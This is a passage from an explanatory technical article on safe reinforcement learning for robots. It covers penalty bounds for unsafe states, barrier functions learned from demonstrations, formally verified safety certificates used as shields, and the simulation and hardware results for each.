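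−(highest reward − lowest reward) × D/C.

The highest and lowest rewards here are those for a single step. D is the largest average number of steps to finish among policies that always finish. C measures how much the agent's choices affect safety, and is in effect the smallest difference in risk between two policies that are not equally safe.

Suppose the warehouse robot loses 1 at every step, to give it a reason to hurry, and a run ends when it reaches the bench or enters the walkway. With D = 10 and C = 1, the penalty must be more than 10. If it were only 5, a robot ten steps from the bench but next to the walkway would lose less by driving onto the walkway (5) than by going to the bench (10). If the robot's choices changed its risk by only 10 percentage points, C would be 0.1 and the penalty would have to be more than 100.

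A smaller penalty can also be enough. If the safe route already earns more than the unsafe one, the robot needs no penalty at all. *ROSARL* therefore goes too far in stating that any penalty below the bound makes the best policy unsafe.

Designers rarely know D or C, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues let the agent estimate the penalty as it learns, using the difference between the highest and lowest returns it has predicted from any state. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) use the same rule in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* and note that it has no settings to tune. In the earlier paper's hardest test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The robot collided far less often with the estimated penalty than with ordinary training or either of two constrained methods with a budget of zero, but it also earned less reward.

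The theorem defines a safe policy as one with the lowest achievable risk, which may be well above zero. In one of the test grids, the agent starts next to lava, and a random move replaces its chosen one 25% of the time. If one of the four directions leads into the lava, the first move has a risk of at least about 6% whatever the agent chooses. Neither a penalty nor a shield can remove that risk.

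The theorem also applies only to the best policy, which training may not find. As with any penalty, the agent still enters unsafe states during training, so a team that must avoid every accident can use this method only in a simulator.

### When the forbidden area is learned

Shields usually start from a written rule, but designers can also build a filter from demonstrations. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, do this with a barrier function. This is a function B of the robot's state that is above 0 in safe states and below 0 in unsafe ones. The filter chooses the action closest to what the robot's ordinary controller wants, provided that

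rate of change of B ≥ −α × B,

where α is a positive constant.

For a robot that can stop instantly, B could be its distance from the walkway in metres. With α = 1 per second, the robot can approach at up to 3 m/s when it is 3 m away, 1 m/s at 1 m and 0.1 m/s at 10 cm, so it slows down as it gets closer and never reaches the walkway. For a robot that needs time to stop, B also has to fall to 0 while the robot can still brake in time.

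Yang and Sibai assume that designers know how the robot moves and have a controller that does the task but ignores safety. Their method learns the filter in three steps:

1. Over several rounds, use inverse constraint learning to train a neural network that marks the states the demonstrators avoided. The controller with its current filter takes the place of the trained policy.
2. Run the unfiltered controller in simulation and use the network to label each state safe or unsafe.
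3. Train a second network, B, to be positive in the safe states, negative in the unsafe ones, and to satisfy the condition above during safe movements.

They compared the result with a barrier trained in the same way on correct labels.

| Simulated task | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, correct labels | Goal reached, learned labels | Goal reached, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
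| Balancing a pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car at constant speed | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Drone avoiding the ground | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

A filter with a correct barrier function would prevent all collisions. The drone still crashed in 1.5% of runs when the barrier was trained on correct labels, so the training itself introduced some errors. Learned labels added many more. Updating the barrier in every round made training slower but reduced the drone's collision rate from 17.1% to 9.3%. Two older methods of learning a barrier from demonstrations had collision rates of 66% and 75% on this task.

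Yang and Sibai learn both the forbidden area and the barrier, without formally verifying either. They acknowledge that neural barriers lack the correctness guarantees of older methods. The collision rates were measured in simulated runs, so they are no more a guarantee than those of any other trained policy.

### Checking a learned filter

Checking the barrier on more simulated states would still leave gaps between them. A formal verifier instead proves that a condition holds at every point in a region, or finds a point where it fails. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, use one to check a learned function V that is at or below 0 in the states it certifies as safe. The verifier has to prove two things:

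- every certified state obeys the written safety rule
- from every certified state, a fixed backup controller moves the robot to another certified state.

If the check fails, the verifier returns a state where the function is wrong, and training continues with that example. This can take many rounds, so Clement and colleagues first use decision trees to find whole regions of errors. On a simulated robot arm, their method took an average of 29 minutes to produce a verified function, compared with about 2.2 hours for a 2025 method that searches for errors one at a time.

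Once the function passes, it works as a shield. Before each action, the program predicts the next state. If that state is certified, the robot takes the action; otherwise, the backup controller takes over. By the same reasoning as in the warehouse grid, a robot that starts in a certified state never leaves the certified states. The proof assumes the model of the robot's movement is exact.

The verified functions were small, with two layers of 32 units, and were for systems that two to six numbers can describe. Their certified regions were also conservative. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the region covered only 45% of the states from which the backup controller stayed safe in simulation, and on the other four tasks it covered between 62% and 97%. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) presents a verifiable filter that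 does not need a model of the robot, but leaves high-dimensional continuous control to future work. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) addresses how to check neural barriers like Yang and Sibai's.

Clement and colleagues also tested their filter on a model racing car that had to steer around obstacles. In a realistic simulator, the ordinary controller crashed in all five runs, the backup controller alone crashed in four, and the car with the filter crashed in none. The same filter then steered a physical car past six obstacles. Five runs are too few to show that crashes are rare, since a true crash rate as high as 45% is compatible with seeing none.

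The backup controller's crashes suggest that the proof did not fully apply. If the car had started in a certified state and moved exactly as the model predicted, the backup controller would never have crashed. The verified model keeps the free space on each side of the car constant, but obstacles change that space, and the simulator added a steering delay. The shielded car's success therefore probably depended partly on its path planner and emergency braking, as well as on the verified function.

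In this work, people wrote the safety rule and the verifier checked a learned function against it. A verifier could also check a barrier against a forbidden area learned from demonstrations, but this check would not show whether that area was correct.
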